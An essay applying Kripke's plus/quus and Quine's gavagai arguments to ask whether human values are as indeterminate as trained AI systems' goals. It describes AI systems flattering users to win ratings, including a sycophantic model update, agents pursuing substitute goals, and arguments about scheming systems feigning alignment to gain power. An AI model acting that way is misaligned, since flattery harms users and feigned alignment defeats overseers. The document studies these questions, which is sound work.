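# Are human values as indeterminate as the goals of AI systems?

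## What it means for a goal to be indeterminate

A goal is indeterminate when no fact, known or unknown, settles what it is a goal for. The idea comes from twentieth-century arguments about language by the American philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Saul Kripke, who gave reasons to think that nothing about a speaker fixes what the speaker's words mean. The same reasoning extends to what a person believes, intends or wants. It matters in practice for artificial intelligence because engineers produce AI systems by training them and must then work out what those systems are aiming at. If no fact settles a machine's aims, perhaps no fact settles people's aims either, and then the "human values" that many developers want their systems to match would also be indeterminate.

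The content of a goal is the condition that would satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of a desire to smoke a Bolivar Number 3 cigar, which smoking a Café Crème would not satisfy. Likewise, a person who intends to see a play on Wednesday fulfils that intention by going, not by staying at home to grade exams. A goal's content therefore sorts possible outcomes into successes and failures, including outcomes that nobody has yet encountered or imagined. This creates a problem, because any record of what a person or a machine has done so far covers only a few of these outcomes.

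### Missing evidence and missing facts

Suppose a man walks to the same bakery every morning, buys a roll and talks to the baker for ten minutes. A neighbour who watches him cannot tell whether he goes for the bread or for the company. Philosophers call this underdetermination, when the available evidence fits several goals, though one of them may be the real one. The neighbour could learn more by waiting for the baker's day off and seeing whether the man still goes in.

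Suppose a woman has wanted for years to live near the sea, and someone offers her a flat forty minutes' drive from the coast. She has never thought about how close it would have to be. On Monday she says living there would give her what she wanted, and on Thursday, after a bad drive, she says it wouldn't. A long conversation might bring out something that decides the matter, but her wish may never have been exact enough for that. In that case her goal is indeterminate on this point, and even a complete record of her brain and her life would not settle whether the flat satisfies it.

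Her wish is only mildly indeterminate. A cottage on the beach clearly satisfies it and a village in the Alps clearly does not, so only the borderline cases are unsettled. The philosophical arguments are far more radical because they cast doubt on even the cases that seem clear.

### Plus and quus

Kripke gave the radical version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book that presents an argument he found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Take someone who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. (Everyone has some such limit, since the numbers go on for ever and people do not.) She now meets the problem 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. In the past, he suggests, she used the plus sign for a different function, "quus", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out as Kripke defined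 it:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Plus and quus give the same result for every sum she has done. If she meant quus, then 5 is the answer that fits her past use of the plus sign. Quus is a deviant rule, meaning one that agrees with the intended rule in every case met so far but departs from it later.

Kripke calls the suggestion that anyone means quus wild, and he has no doubt that it is false. But if it is false, some fact about the woman must make it false, and the sceptic asks which fact that is. It must determine that she meant plus and not quus, and it must also show why 125 is the answer she *ought* to give, not just that she will give it. The second requirement matters for goals as well, because an agent can fail at its goal, and whatever determines the goal must allow for that failure.

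The sceptic is asking whether any fact makes it true that she meant plus, and his concessions rule out a puzzle about memory or arithmetic. He agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and he grants that she remembers her past perfectly and calculates without error. She may cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that a doubt about knowledge would have to depend on limits to what people can find out, and here there are none. She can consult her whole behavioural, mental and physical history. If she still cannot find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, the natural conclusion is that no such fact exists.

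The argument can be stated without the sceptic. Its first premise is that if she means addition by the plus sign, some fact about her mental life, her dispositions or her social history makes it so. (A disposition is what a person or system would do in a given circumstance, whether or not it arises.) The second premise is that no such fact makes it so. It follows that she does not mean addition. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Kripke defends by considering the candidate facts one at a time and rejecting each.

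The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg instead thinks that the text contains a real argument about knowledge, modelled on Descartes's doubt about whether he is awake, and that the sceptic needs this argument to reach his conclusion. *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024) defends the more usual reading against her, citing Kripke's remark that even an omniscient being would find nothing to separate plus from quus. The two readings differ only on how the sceptic reaches his conclusion, and on both he ends by denying that there is anything the woman means. Kripke found that result intolerable and looked for a way of talking about meaning that could survive it.

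Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says the argument about the plus sign relies only on features of content, not on anything about the thing that has the content, so it would apply "to anything said to possess content". That includes desires and goals. Suppose a man wants to be honest and has been honest with everybody so far. His record also fits a wish to be honest with everyone he meets before his sixtieth birthday and with nobody after it. This wish is absurd, as quus is, but the sceptic asks what makes it false that he has it.

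### Gavagai

Quine reached a similar conclusion earlier by a different argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example of a linguist among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit". A second linguist writes down "undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every yes or no from the speaker fits both translations. The first linguist might point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the words she translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a yes would still fit both translations.

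Noam Chomsky objected that this was only underdetermination. Every theory goes beyond its evidence, including physics, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem that physics doesn't. Even after we choose one complete theory of nature, and so fix all the physical facts, both translations still fit. He also held that the physical facts fix all other facts, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

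The exchange shows that indeterminacy is a much stronger claim than underdetermination. Rival interpretations must fit all the facts, not just all the evidence anyone has or could gather, and someone has to say which facts count. Quine counted only the speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour, a restriction that a critic may well reject. Kripke's sceptic counts every fact, which makes him harder to answer. An interpretation is admissible if it assigns meanings or goals in a way that fits all the facts as well as any rival does, and indeterminacy is the claim that more than one interpretation is admissible.

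### An assistant trained on ratings

A neural network is a very large set of numbers that together turn an input into an output. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the outputs for a set of examples score better on some measure. After training, the network also receives off-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those examples. The adjustments affect its outputs in these cases too, in ways that the examples did not test.

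A company might train an assistant on its users' ratings. During training, people ask for things they can judge for themselves, such as a recipe or a way to stop a tap dripping, and the helpful answer gets the high rating every time. The goal of helping users and the goal of winning high ratings would therefore produce the same behavior throughout training, so the training data cannot distinguish between them. Later, a user excitedly describes her plan to put her savings into a restaurant whose rent will ruin her. An assistant that aims to help would mention the rent, while one that aims for high ratings would praise the menu instead.

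*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines mathematically when training leaves a goal ambiguous. A training environment is ambiguous between the measure that training rewards and a rival goal if, under every set of conditions used in training, exactly the same policies are best for both. The paper's example is a system that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the system may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to catch.

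They then prove that a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable systems may produce the one that simulates the engineer, as long as the engineer would make mistakes somewhere outside training. They also prove that if the engineer makes mistakes during training too, and those mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, every fully capable system will simulate the engineer.

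The assistant is invented, but people do sometimes give high ratings to answers that don't help them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that made the model markedly more flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal, and that the changes had weakened the main one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering models as better and more trustworthy, although those models had the bad effects named in the title. OpenAI wrote that its update "aimed to please the user". This is a natural description, but whether it is literally true of a network, and what would make it true,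 are separate questions from whether the flattery did harm.

### Three worries

Discussions of AI goals often run three worries together:

- (a) No fact settles what the system wants.
- (b) A fact settles it, but our evidence cannot reveal it.
- (c) The system will act harmfully in new cases.

The ratings example can illustrate any of them, which is probably why they blur. Different things would relieve them, though.

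Better evidence helps with (b), the worry about a hidden goal. The neighbour waits for the baker's day off, and researchers can run a similar test on a network. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested trained agents on game levels where the intended goal and a substitute goal call for different moves. The agents performed capably on levels where the goals agree. Where the goals differ, poor scores on the intended goal went with high scores on the substitute, though nobody had used the substitute in training. This is good evidence that the agents were pursuing something else and had not simply lost their skill. But no test of this kind can answer Kripke's sceptic, whose concern is (a), the absence of any fact, because further deviant rules agree with the substitute goal on every level tested.

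Harmful conduct, worry (c), can be present without the other two. A company might know for certain that its assistant is pursuing ratings, and the woman with the restaurant would still lose her savings. Harmful conduct can also become apparent before anyone has settled what the system's goal is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It may have wanted to reach that place, or it may have wanted the coin and had a fixed idea of where coins are, but we can see that it will miss the coin without knowing which. And (a) can hold without (c) if the admissible interpretations differ only over cases that never arise or cases where nobody would mind either outcome.

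The theorems of Friedl and colleagues belong with (b) and (c). When Friedl and colleagues write that it is "underdetermined" which policy the system will learn, they mean that training could produce either one. In their framework, an agent is a complete map from possible changes in its environment to the policy it would then follow, so two agents that match in training can still differ in what they would do outside it. The developers have no guarantee about which agent they will get, but nothing in the proof suggests that this agent will have no particular goal.

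A system's hidden goal is connected to its harmful conduct. The forum post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that very different motives can lie behind identical behaviour in training. A system might want reward for its own sake, want long-run power and collect reward as a means to it, or have only a bundle of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded. These motives lead to different behaviour once the system is in use, so knowing the motive helps to predict the conduct. This argument holds only if there is a motive to know, and according to (a) there is none.

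The post then compares AI systems with people, whose appetites for status or risk were shaped in one environment and now drive behaviour in a very different one. Kripke's example also invites the comparison, because the adder in it is a human being. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) has since applied plus and quus to language models. The parity thesis is the claim that sceptical arguments about goal content apply to people exactly as they apply to machines. All three worries have human versions. A voter may be unable to tell what a candidate wants, and an employer may wonder what a trusted clerk will do when left alone with the safe. There may also be no fact about a man who has been honest so far that makes honesty, rather than some deviant alternative, what he wants. If people are in the same position as the assistant, which of the three worries about the assistant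 changes?

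## Why the sceptical argument applies to people and machines alike

Whether people really are in the assistant's position depends on an argument with four steps:

1. The sceptic's argument relies only on what content is like, and on nothing about the kind of thing that has it.
2. An argument of that sort applies equally to anything we credit with content.
3. Goals have content, and we credit both people and trained networks with goals.
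4. Therefore the sceptic's argument applies to people's goals exactly as it applies to networks' goals.

The argument depends mostly on step 1, which comes from the remark about "anything said to possess content" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Boghossian's 1990 work. Boghossian thought that anyone who doubts that words have determinate meanings must also doubt that thoughts do. He wasn't discussing machines, so extending the argument to networks needs separate support.

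The sceptical argument requires only that the agent have some state or event that carries the content. Boghossian points out that without one, a theory that explains content by dispositions would have nothing to describe. The state doesn't need an inner grammar, so a pattern of activity in an artificial neural network seems to qualify as easily as one in a brain.

Kripke argues by elimination, which creates a difficulty for step 1 because a fact that only one kind of agent has might answer him. Step 1 is justified only if each candidate fact fails for reasons that apply to any agent.

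### The record and the inner instruction

A record of past behaviour can't determine what someone means, because it is finite. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, imagines someone who has always called green things "green". He may have meant "grue", which applies to green things until some future New Year's Day and to blue things from then on. Everything he has said fits both meanings. A language model's record may run to trillions of words, but it is also finite.

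Perhaps the woman doing the sum once told herself to add two numbers by counting out a heap of marbles for each, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting only for the heaps she has met so far. If she explains "count" in other words, he can raise the same doubt about those words. Wright tries a cleverer instruction. The man might remember thinking that nothing should have to change colour to stay "green". This excludes grue if by "colour" he meant colour. But he may have meant "schmolor", and a thing that turns from green to blue on the relevant day keeps the same schmolor.

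Developers often give an assistant written instructions, and many models write out a plan before they answer. Suppose both contain the words "help the user". These words might mean helping the user with the kinds of request that came up in training and pleasing the user with every other kind. Adding an explanation of "help" would not rule this out, because the sceptic could reinterpret the explanation too.

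### What the agent would do

Dispositions look more promising because they cover cases that are not in the record. On the simplest dispositional theory, to mean addition is just to be disposed to give the sum. The theory is especially attractive for networks because researchers can copy a network and test the copy on any input it can accept. Kripke objects that dispositions cover only finitely many cases, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, and that they concern what someone would do rather than what she ought to do.

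A person's dispositions to answer run out because people are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls these numbers inaccessible and considers functions that agree with plus on every accessible number but differ from it beyond them. Someone who meant the original quus would reveal it by answering 5 to 68 + 57, but someone who meant one of these functions would never reveal it, because she has no answer to give where they differ from plus.

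The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that finite things commonly have infinitely many dispositions. A glass, for example, would break if someone struck it at any of countless points and angles, even on Alpha Centauri. Boghossian agrees about the glass, because its physical nature is enough to explain all of these breakages. But to get an answer from the woman about an inaccessible number, we would have to change her, perhaps by giving her a brain the size of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that with such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody infers from this that she is disposed to beat him now.

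C. B. Martin and John Heil suggested that she might have the disposition even though it could never show itself, just as a fragile glass stays fragile while a sorcerer stands ready to harden it the moment it falls. Boghossian replies that the sorcerer is outside the glass, whereas the limits on her arithmetic are part of her. Kripke thought that nobody could say what a person with an enlarged brain would do, since she might go mad or begin to quadd. And if we stipulate that she would use the extra capacity to carry out her intention to add, we have assumed the intention that the sceptic asked about.

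A language model can take in only so much text at once, and beyond that limit it too has no disposition to answer either way. Engineers can sometimes raise the limit and observe what the larger system does, so Kripke's point about ignorance has less force here than for brains. But the larger system will also have a limit, and another quus-like function can diverge from addition beyond it.

The finitude problem is therefore quite general, but it is modest because it leaves unsettled only cases that the agent could never deal with. For example, a man's wish to be honest might not settle how he should answer a question that takes a thousand years to ask.

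The problem of error arises in ordinary cases. Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and is bad at it. But if he means whatever function his answers fit, he means some other function and computes it perfectly. Defenders of this theory can count only the answers he gives in good conditions, when he is rested and the room is quiet. Kripke replies that Smith may forget to carry even when he is well rested. Boghossian adds that good conditions differ between creatures. Jabba the Hutt, the slug-like alien in the *Star Wars* films, might do his best arithmetic without sleep, in harsh light and amid noise. If meaning addition required correct answers under conditions that suit humans, he could not mean addition, which is implausible.

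Good conditions are even harder to define for a network, which doesn't sleep and may answer differently when a user rewords the question. When the assistant praises the menu of a doomed restaurant, the praise is an error if the assistant aims to help and a success if it aims for high ratings. We have to know the goal before we can classify the praise, and a complete list of the assistant's dispositions would include the praise either way.

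Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition yields only what the woman *would* say, not what she *ought* to say. This would hold even for an agent who never made mistakes and never died. Boghossian is not sure that meaning strictly involves an "ought". Even if the concept of meaning does, the property it refers to might still be a disposition, just as a utilitarian can hold that goodness consists in producing happiness without thinking that this is what the word "good" means. His own argument is that her meaning plus helps to explain why she is disposed to say 125, and since nothing explains itself, her meaning plus can't be that disposition. Explanations by goals have the same form, whether we say that a man tends to return lost wallets because he wants to be honest or that a model tends to flatter because it wants approval.

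The kind of agent may matter on some readings of Kripke's "ought". Several commentators think he demands a state that guides the speaker, that she can cite as her reason, and that she knows about without having to work it out. These demands apply to a thinking speaker and need not apply to a network. If the sceptic relies on them, step 1 is false. That would be odd, because a fact about dispositions might then be enough to give a network a goal but not enough to give a person one. The parity argument is safer if it relies only on the weaker demand that something must determine which cases count as success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this demand alone is enough to raise the sceptic's question.

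### Kripke on machines

Kripke discusses machines because someone might answer the sceptic by saying that the woman is, or has built, a machine whose workings embody addition, and that perhaps these workings settle what she meant. He returned to the subject in 1984, in lectures against functionalism, which in its best-known version treats mental states as states of a program that the brain runs. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out his case from a transcript.

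A program is abstract, and the machine that runs it is a physical object with a fixed amount of storage. Kripke explained that such a machine can add but that no program on it will give the right product for every multiplication. Real machines also break down. Burgess invents "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. Every output a real multiplying machine will ever produce fits multiplication and nultiplication equally well.

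A machine's physical makeup alone doesn't show what working properly would be, so we can't establish that it multiplies by saying that it would give the product if it worked properly. Suppose an adding machine suddenly gives 5. Feser (2012), in *kripke contra computationalism*, explains that this is a malfunction if the machine is running a program for addition, and the correct output if it is running one for quaddition. But we were trying to find out which program it is running. Burgess restates the point as one about logical form. "This device is malfunctioning as an adder" arguably describes a physical property, but "this device is malfunctioning" does not. We may be able to learn from physics that a device fails as an adder and succeeds as a quadder, but not which of the two it is.

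We hardly notice the gap between what a pocket calculator does and what it is meant to compute, because we know what its makers wanted. Kripke asks us to imagine a machine that fell from the sky, so that we have no designer's intentions to consult. The same is true of a brain, unless a god designed it and has told us its purpose.

A trained network falls somewhere between the calculator and the brain. Engineers wrote the training program and hoped for a helpful assistant, but nobody chose the numbers inside the network one by one or had in mind the procedure it carries out. The engineers' hopes may settle what the assistant is *for*, but not what it aims at, since an assistant that flatters its users may fail its makers and still be doing what it aims to do. Those hopes are also human intentions, and the sceptic is asking about those too.

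Burgess remarks that you can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying, whereas he will say that he is multiplying. You can now ask a language model and get the same answer. This doesn't help, because the sceptic's question about the model's answer is the one Burgess raises about his own, namely what makes "multiplying" mean multiplication when Burgess says it.

### Simplicity, feeling and a basic state of meaning

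Perhaps the woman meant plus because it is simpler than quus. Kripke answers that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, and the sceptic doubts that there is a fact. David Lewis gave the idea a stronger form, holding that some ways of going on really are more alike than others, whatever anyone thinks. For him, adding is a more natural thing to intend because it is the same sort of thing throughout, while quadding involves a switch. On this view, her use and the structure of the world together fix what she means. Burgess compares this to splitting a crystal, where a clumsy tap is enough because the crystal already has a plane along which it splits, though he admits that he can respond to such metaphysics only with disbelief.

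Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Other critics object that a speaker knows what she means without comparing how natural the options are. That objection doesn't apply to networks, which might have goals without knowing what those goals are. Lewis's appeal to naturalness would therefore work at least as well for networks as for people. But it might not pick out the goal developers had in mind, since winning high ratings is hardly a less natural goal than helping users.

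Felt experience is the candidate that most obviously separates people from machines. Kripke argues that even if meaning plus had a feel of its own, that feel would give the woman no reason to answer 125 rather than 5, just as a headache that came with every sum would give her none. If he is right, the sceptical argument applies equally to people and networks whether or not networks feel anything, because feeling doesn't settle what people mean.

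But his reply assumes that experience is something like an ache or a patch of colour. Burgess thinks there is something it is like to say to oneself that Donald Trump will lose an election, and that people share this experience whether the thought delights or disappoints them. He grants, though, that meaning has no feel of its own, and he doesn't claim that experience distinguishes multiplication from nultiplication. Philosophers who hold that conscious thought has content in its own right do claim this kind of thing, and if they are correct, step 1 fails here.

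Finally, meaning plus might be a basic state that does not consist in anything else. Kripke concedes that this view may be irrefutable but calls it "desperate". He finds it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many sums that nobody has considered, and how a person could be so sure of being in that state. The first objection applies to any finite system, including a network. The second concerns people's knowledge of their own minds, so it would not apply to a network that had such a state without knowing it.

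### Quine on one's own language

Quine thought that his linguist's problem with the meaning of "gavagai" extends to her own word "rabbit". Radical translation, he wrote, "begins at home". Hossein Khani, in *Quine and First-Person Authority*, quotes his method for showing this. A translator with two manuals that both fit the facts uses one to translate an English sentence into the foreign language and the other to translate it back. "There's a rabbit" might return as "There's an undetached rabbit-part". The result is a perverse translation of English into English, yet it fits everything that English speakers are disposed to say.

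Hossein Khani argues that Quine could not have confined indeterminacy to foreign languages. If the linguist's own words had determinate meanings, the native speaker's would too, and the linguist would only lack evidence about what they were. An engineer who writes down what an assistant should want is in a similar position. Her phrase "helping users" can also be read in more than one way, so she can't treat it as a fixed standard for interpreting the assistant's network.

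Blackburn objected that he knows what he means when he says that rabbits are good to eat, and John Searle similarly appealed to his own case. Hossein Khani replies on Quine's behalf that such knowledge would have to be about facts beyond the physical ones, and Quine recognised none. Quine's position therefore makes it easy to treat people and language models alike, because the models also have the verbal dispositions he counts as relevant, and he excludes from the start anything else that might set people apart.

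### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting the argument

A reader who finds no fault in the sceptic's reasoning can accept that neither people nor networks have determinate goals. Another reader can reply that people plainly do mean addition by "plus" and want particular things, so the argument must contain a mistake. According to Boghossian, Scott Soames responds this way because the claim that nobody has ever meant anything by a word looks self-refuting.

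Boghossian (1990) went further and argued that it is incoherent to deny the reality of content. In *Transcendentalism about Content*, Devitt (1990) replies that all such arguments share a strategy that begs the question. The sceptic can, for instance, reject his opponents' account of what a denial is, along with the rest of their beliefs about content. If Devitt is right, nobody can refute the sceptic just by pointing out that he is saying something meaningful. One can still reasonably reject the sceptic's argument if one is more certain that people want things than that all its premises are true.

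It doesn't show which premise is false, and whether the sceptical conclusion holds for networks depends on which one is. In Soames's reconstruction, if the woman meant addition, then either facts of other kinds determined this or it was a basic fact. Kripke rejects both options. Dispositionalists defend the first, and non-reductionists defend the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a recent dispositional theory by Jared Warren. On this theory, Jones means addition if he is stably disposed to give the sum in the great majority of normal situations, where he is clear-headed and not drunk, exhausted or drugged. His disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong answers to right ones shrinks towards zero as he does more sums. The encyclopedia objects that Jones might have this disposition but mean some quus-like function, so that nearly all his answers are wrong. To exclude that, the definition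 of a normal situation would apparently have to include his meaning addition. Warren could fairly answer that the objection assumes that what Jones means can differ from what he is stably disposed to answer, which Warren denies. He would still have to deal with inaccessible numbers, for which Jones gives no answers to count.

Other dispositionalists appeal to more dispositions, or to more complex ones. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections apply only to theories that tie each word to its own disposition, not to theories on which all of a person's dispositions together determine what all her words mean. Broome (2012) analyses rule-following as acting on a disposition more complex than the kind Boghossian considers.

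If a theory of this kind succeeds, it should give networks determinate goals too. A network has dispositions, and we can describe its normal operation, with sound hardware and uncorrupted input, without mentioning any goal. But the theory would assign the goal that fits those dispositions, which may not be the one the developers intended. On such a theory, an assistant that consistently praises ruinous plans in normal operation probably doesn't have the goal of helping.

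In a 2015 paper, Boghossian argues that if only natural facts, meaning physical and functional ones, determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. But he is sympathetic to the view that facts about mental content are irreducible. Kripke called such facts mysterious, but Boghossian thinks he needed to argue that something is wrong with them and didn't. Non-reductionists can also say more about content than that it is basic. Claudine Verheggen, for example, argues that nobody could have thoughts without interacting with another person and a shared world, though she doesn't offer this as a reductive explanation of content.

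This reply doesn't automatically extend to networks. If no physical or functional description of a person explains why she means plus, inspecting a network's numbers and outputs won't by itself show whether the network has a determinate goal. A non-reductionist can agree that the sceptic's question is the same for both and still hold that only people have the basic facts that answer it. But she would then need a reason for treating people and networks differently, and the claim that content is basic is not such a reason.

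## The view that shared indeterminacy removes the worry about AI

One reply to people who worry that no fact settles what an AI system wants is that no fact settles what they want either, and they get along well enough. This is a *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), which is often a poor form of argument, since a doctor who smokes may still be right that her patient should stop. But the reply is fair against anyone who treats indeterminacy as a defect that only machines have.

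If the sceptic's argument applies equally to people and networks, then human values are as indeterminate as the goals of AI systems. To conclude from this that the worry about AI is groundless, we need a further premise, which proponents of this view seldom state. The premise is that what we tolerate in people is harmless in machines. But we tolerate things in people for particular reasons, and those reasons may not apply to machines. The premise must also hold for all three worries about a system's goal: that no fact settles it, that we can't discover it, and that the system will do harm in new cases.

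### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine, which he calls a two-bitser ("two bits" is slang for a quarter). The detector accepts a quarter by going into a certain physical state. Some metal slugs also put it into that state, and it occasionally rejects a good quarter. These count as mistakes, but not because of anything inside the detector. If we described it as a detector of quarters and slugs, it would be right to accept the slugs. According to Dennett, it is a quarter detector only because its designers, owners and users all intend it to be one.

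Suppose somebody now ships the detector to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as a US quarter but a different design. The mechanism works as before, but state Q is now correct when a quarter-balboa causes it and mistaken when a US quarter does. The state's meaning has changed without any change in the machine, so that meaning must come from how people use the machine.

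Philosophers call this derived intentionality, which is meaning or purpose that a thing has only because something else gave it. John Searle argued that computers have only this kind, while human thought has meaning of its own, and many people have taken this to show that computers can't think. The usual response, according to Nanay's *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (2006), is to claim that computers have underived purposes too. Daniel Dennett instead denied that people have any, and held that a shopping list in the head has no more meaning of its own than one on paper. He argued that natural selection built us as "survival machines" for our genes, in Richard Dawkins's phrase, and that our purposes come from that process as the detector's come from its engineers.

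A selection history is the process, natural selection or training, that kept some traits because of their effects. It doesn't specify what those traits are for. Dennett holds that when the evidence supports more than one answer well, no fact settles which is right. He imagines a people who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. When visitors show them acetylene, another explosive gas, they call it glug too. Their past use and present dispositions fit both "methane" and the broader "hydrocarbon gas". Dennett thinks that until someone teaches them chemistry, no fact settles whether that was a mistake.

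Dennett's view is milder than that of Kripke's sceptic. He allows that a thing's purpose is sometimes obvious, and he finds indeterminacy only where two sensible readings compete, as with the woman who wanted to live near the sea. He need not take seriously the idea that "glug" means methane until next Tuesday and custard afterwards. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that Quine's indeterminacy thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests, and that Dennett makes opponents needlessly by defending it. If Bennett is right, someone can accept that human and machine purposes are equally derived without thinking that all goals are radically indeterminate.

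An assistant that a company trained on its users' ratings fits Dennett's account well. "It is for helping users" and "it is for winning ratings" both make good sense of its training, so there may be no fact about which is correct. Natural selection may have favoured comforting a grieving friend both because it helped the friend and because it raised the comforter's standing. If so, a similar doubt arises about a man who comforts his friend, but we still trust him.

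Dennett was arguing about whether computers can think, so the reassurance about AI extends his argument beyond what he claims here. It depends on the unstated premise that if a derived and partly unsettled purpose does no harm in a person, it does no harm in a machine. The reassurance is a good answer to worry (a). Anyone troubled merely because no deeper fact fixes a machine's aims should be just as troubled about her sister's aims, though hardly anyone is.

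Shared indeterminacy doesn't answer (c), as the two-bitser illustrates. Dennett supposes that a new kind of slug becomes common, and he expects the engineers to build a more sensitive detector. The owner loses drinks to slugs whether or not a deeper fact makes the device a quarter detector, and the engineers can fix the problem without settling that question. They stop improving the detector when further improvements would cost more than the stolen drinks. An AI system's errors may do much more harm, and knowing that people's purposes are also derived doesn't reduce that harm.

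On Dennett's view, worry (b) becomes the worry that developers don't know what a system would do in circumstances they haven't tried, which is part of what they need to know to interpret it sensibly. He denies that there is a hidden text recording the system's real purpose, so there is no such text for developers to be ignorant of.

### Does natural selection give people their purposes?

Bence Nanay thinks Dennett's symmetry fails on biological grounds. If a computer's purpose is derived, its programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer is for. The symmetry therefore requires natural selection to do the same for human minds, not just to be part of the explanation. For example, Nanay's shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived.

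Some philosophers of biology doubt that selection explains an individual's traits even in part. Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose a woman has a useful trait through a mutation, her brother dies young, and her daughter inherits the trait. The daughter has it because of the mutation and inheritance, and she would have it whether or not her uncle had survived. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations. Nanay has also argued against Sober, but he points out that Dennett needs the disputed claim that selection helps to explain an individual's traits.

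His other objection would stand even if Sober were wrong. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it, or things of its type, to open bottles. My heart is for pumping blood, on the parallel account, because selection favoured my ancestors' hearts for pumping blood. This works only if my heart and theirs belong to the same type, so we need to know what makes something a heart:

- If hearts are the things whose function is to pump blood, the account is circular, because function is what it was supposed to explain.
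- If hearts are things of a certain shape and structure, the account leaves out malformed hearts, and it can't cover both fish, whose hearts have one auricle, and crocodiles, whose hearts have two separate ventricles.
- If hearts are things that descend from the same ancestral trait through copied genes, the account groups too much together. An eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share such a descent, and they are plainly different types of trait.

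Limiting the last answer to recent ancestors would wrongly separate the eagle's eye from the amphibian's eye, which belong together despite the same gap in time. Nanay thinks the only relevant difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same function but began to favour forelimbs for a new one, and this difference brings function back into the definition.

Neander and Alex Rosenberg answered Nanay in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions* (2012). According to Nanay's summary in *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context* (2012), they propose that traits form lineages, which we can divide wherever the selection pressure on them changes. Each stretch then gives us both a type and a function, and neither depends on the other. Nanay replies that we need types to pick out a lineage in the first place. To put his heart and his mother's in the same lineage, we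 must already have identified an organ in her body as a heart.

A defender might try to trace the lineage through the physical copying of genes and the growth of embryos, without using the word "heart", and it isn't obvious that this must fail. But if Nanay is right, the difficulty would affect people more than networks, because the network a company deploys is normally a copy of the one that training adjusted, and it is clear what makes the two the same type. Machines would then have derived purposes in a sense in which people don't. Nanay concludes only that Dennett hasn't shown computers' intentionality to be like ours, not that it differs or that computers can't think.

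Nanay hasn't shown that people's purposes are determinate, either. On his theory, a trait's function depends on what that very trait would do for the organism's fitness if things were slightly different, and on what the person asking wants to explain. Suppose a mutation changes an organ so that it would be much more useful in another environment. A biologist who holds the environment fixed will say that the organ keeps its old function. One who holds the organ fixed and varies the environment may say that it already has a new one. Nanay regards this flexibility as an advantage, so although he criticizes Dennett, he too allows more than one correct answer to what something is for.

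### The frog and the fly

The reply to worry (a) may therefore survive Nanay's objections. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) try to draw a much stronger conclusion from the comparison with evolved creatures. They argue against the fear of scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. A report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for this fear. According to the argument, almost any long-term goal could lead a capable system to scheme, because pleasing its trainers first would help it pursue that goal later. Developers would welcome far fewer goals, so the argument's conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer.

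Belrose and Pope respond with a parody about addition. A network learns to add two numbers, each below 10,000, from 992 examples. There are 100,000,000 such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that agree with every example is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

Nearly all the rules that fit the examples give wrong answers on new sums. Counting the rules would therefore lead us to expect the network to learn one of these, but networks trained on this problem do generalize to new sums. So the fact that most of the rules that fit are bad doesn't show that training will probably select a bad one.

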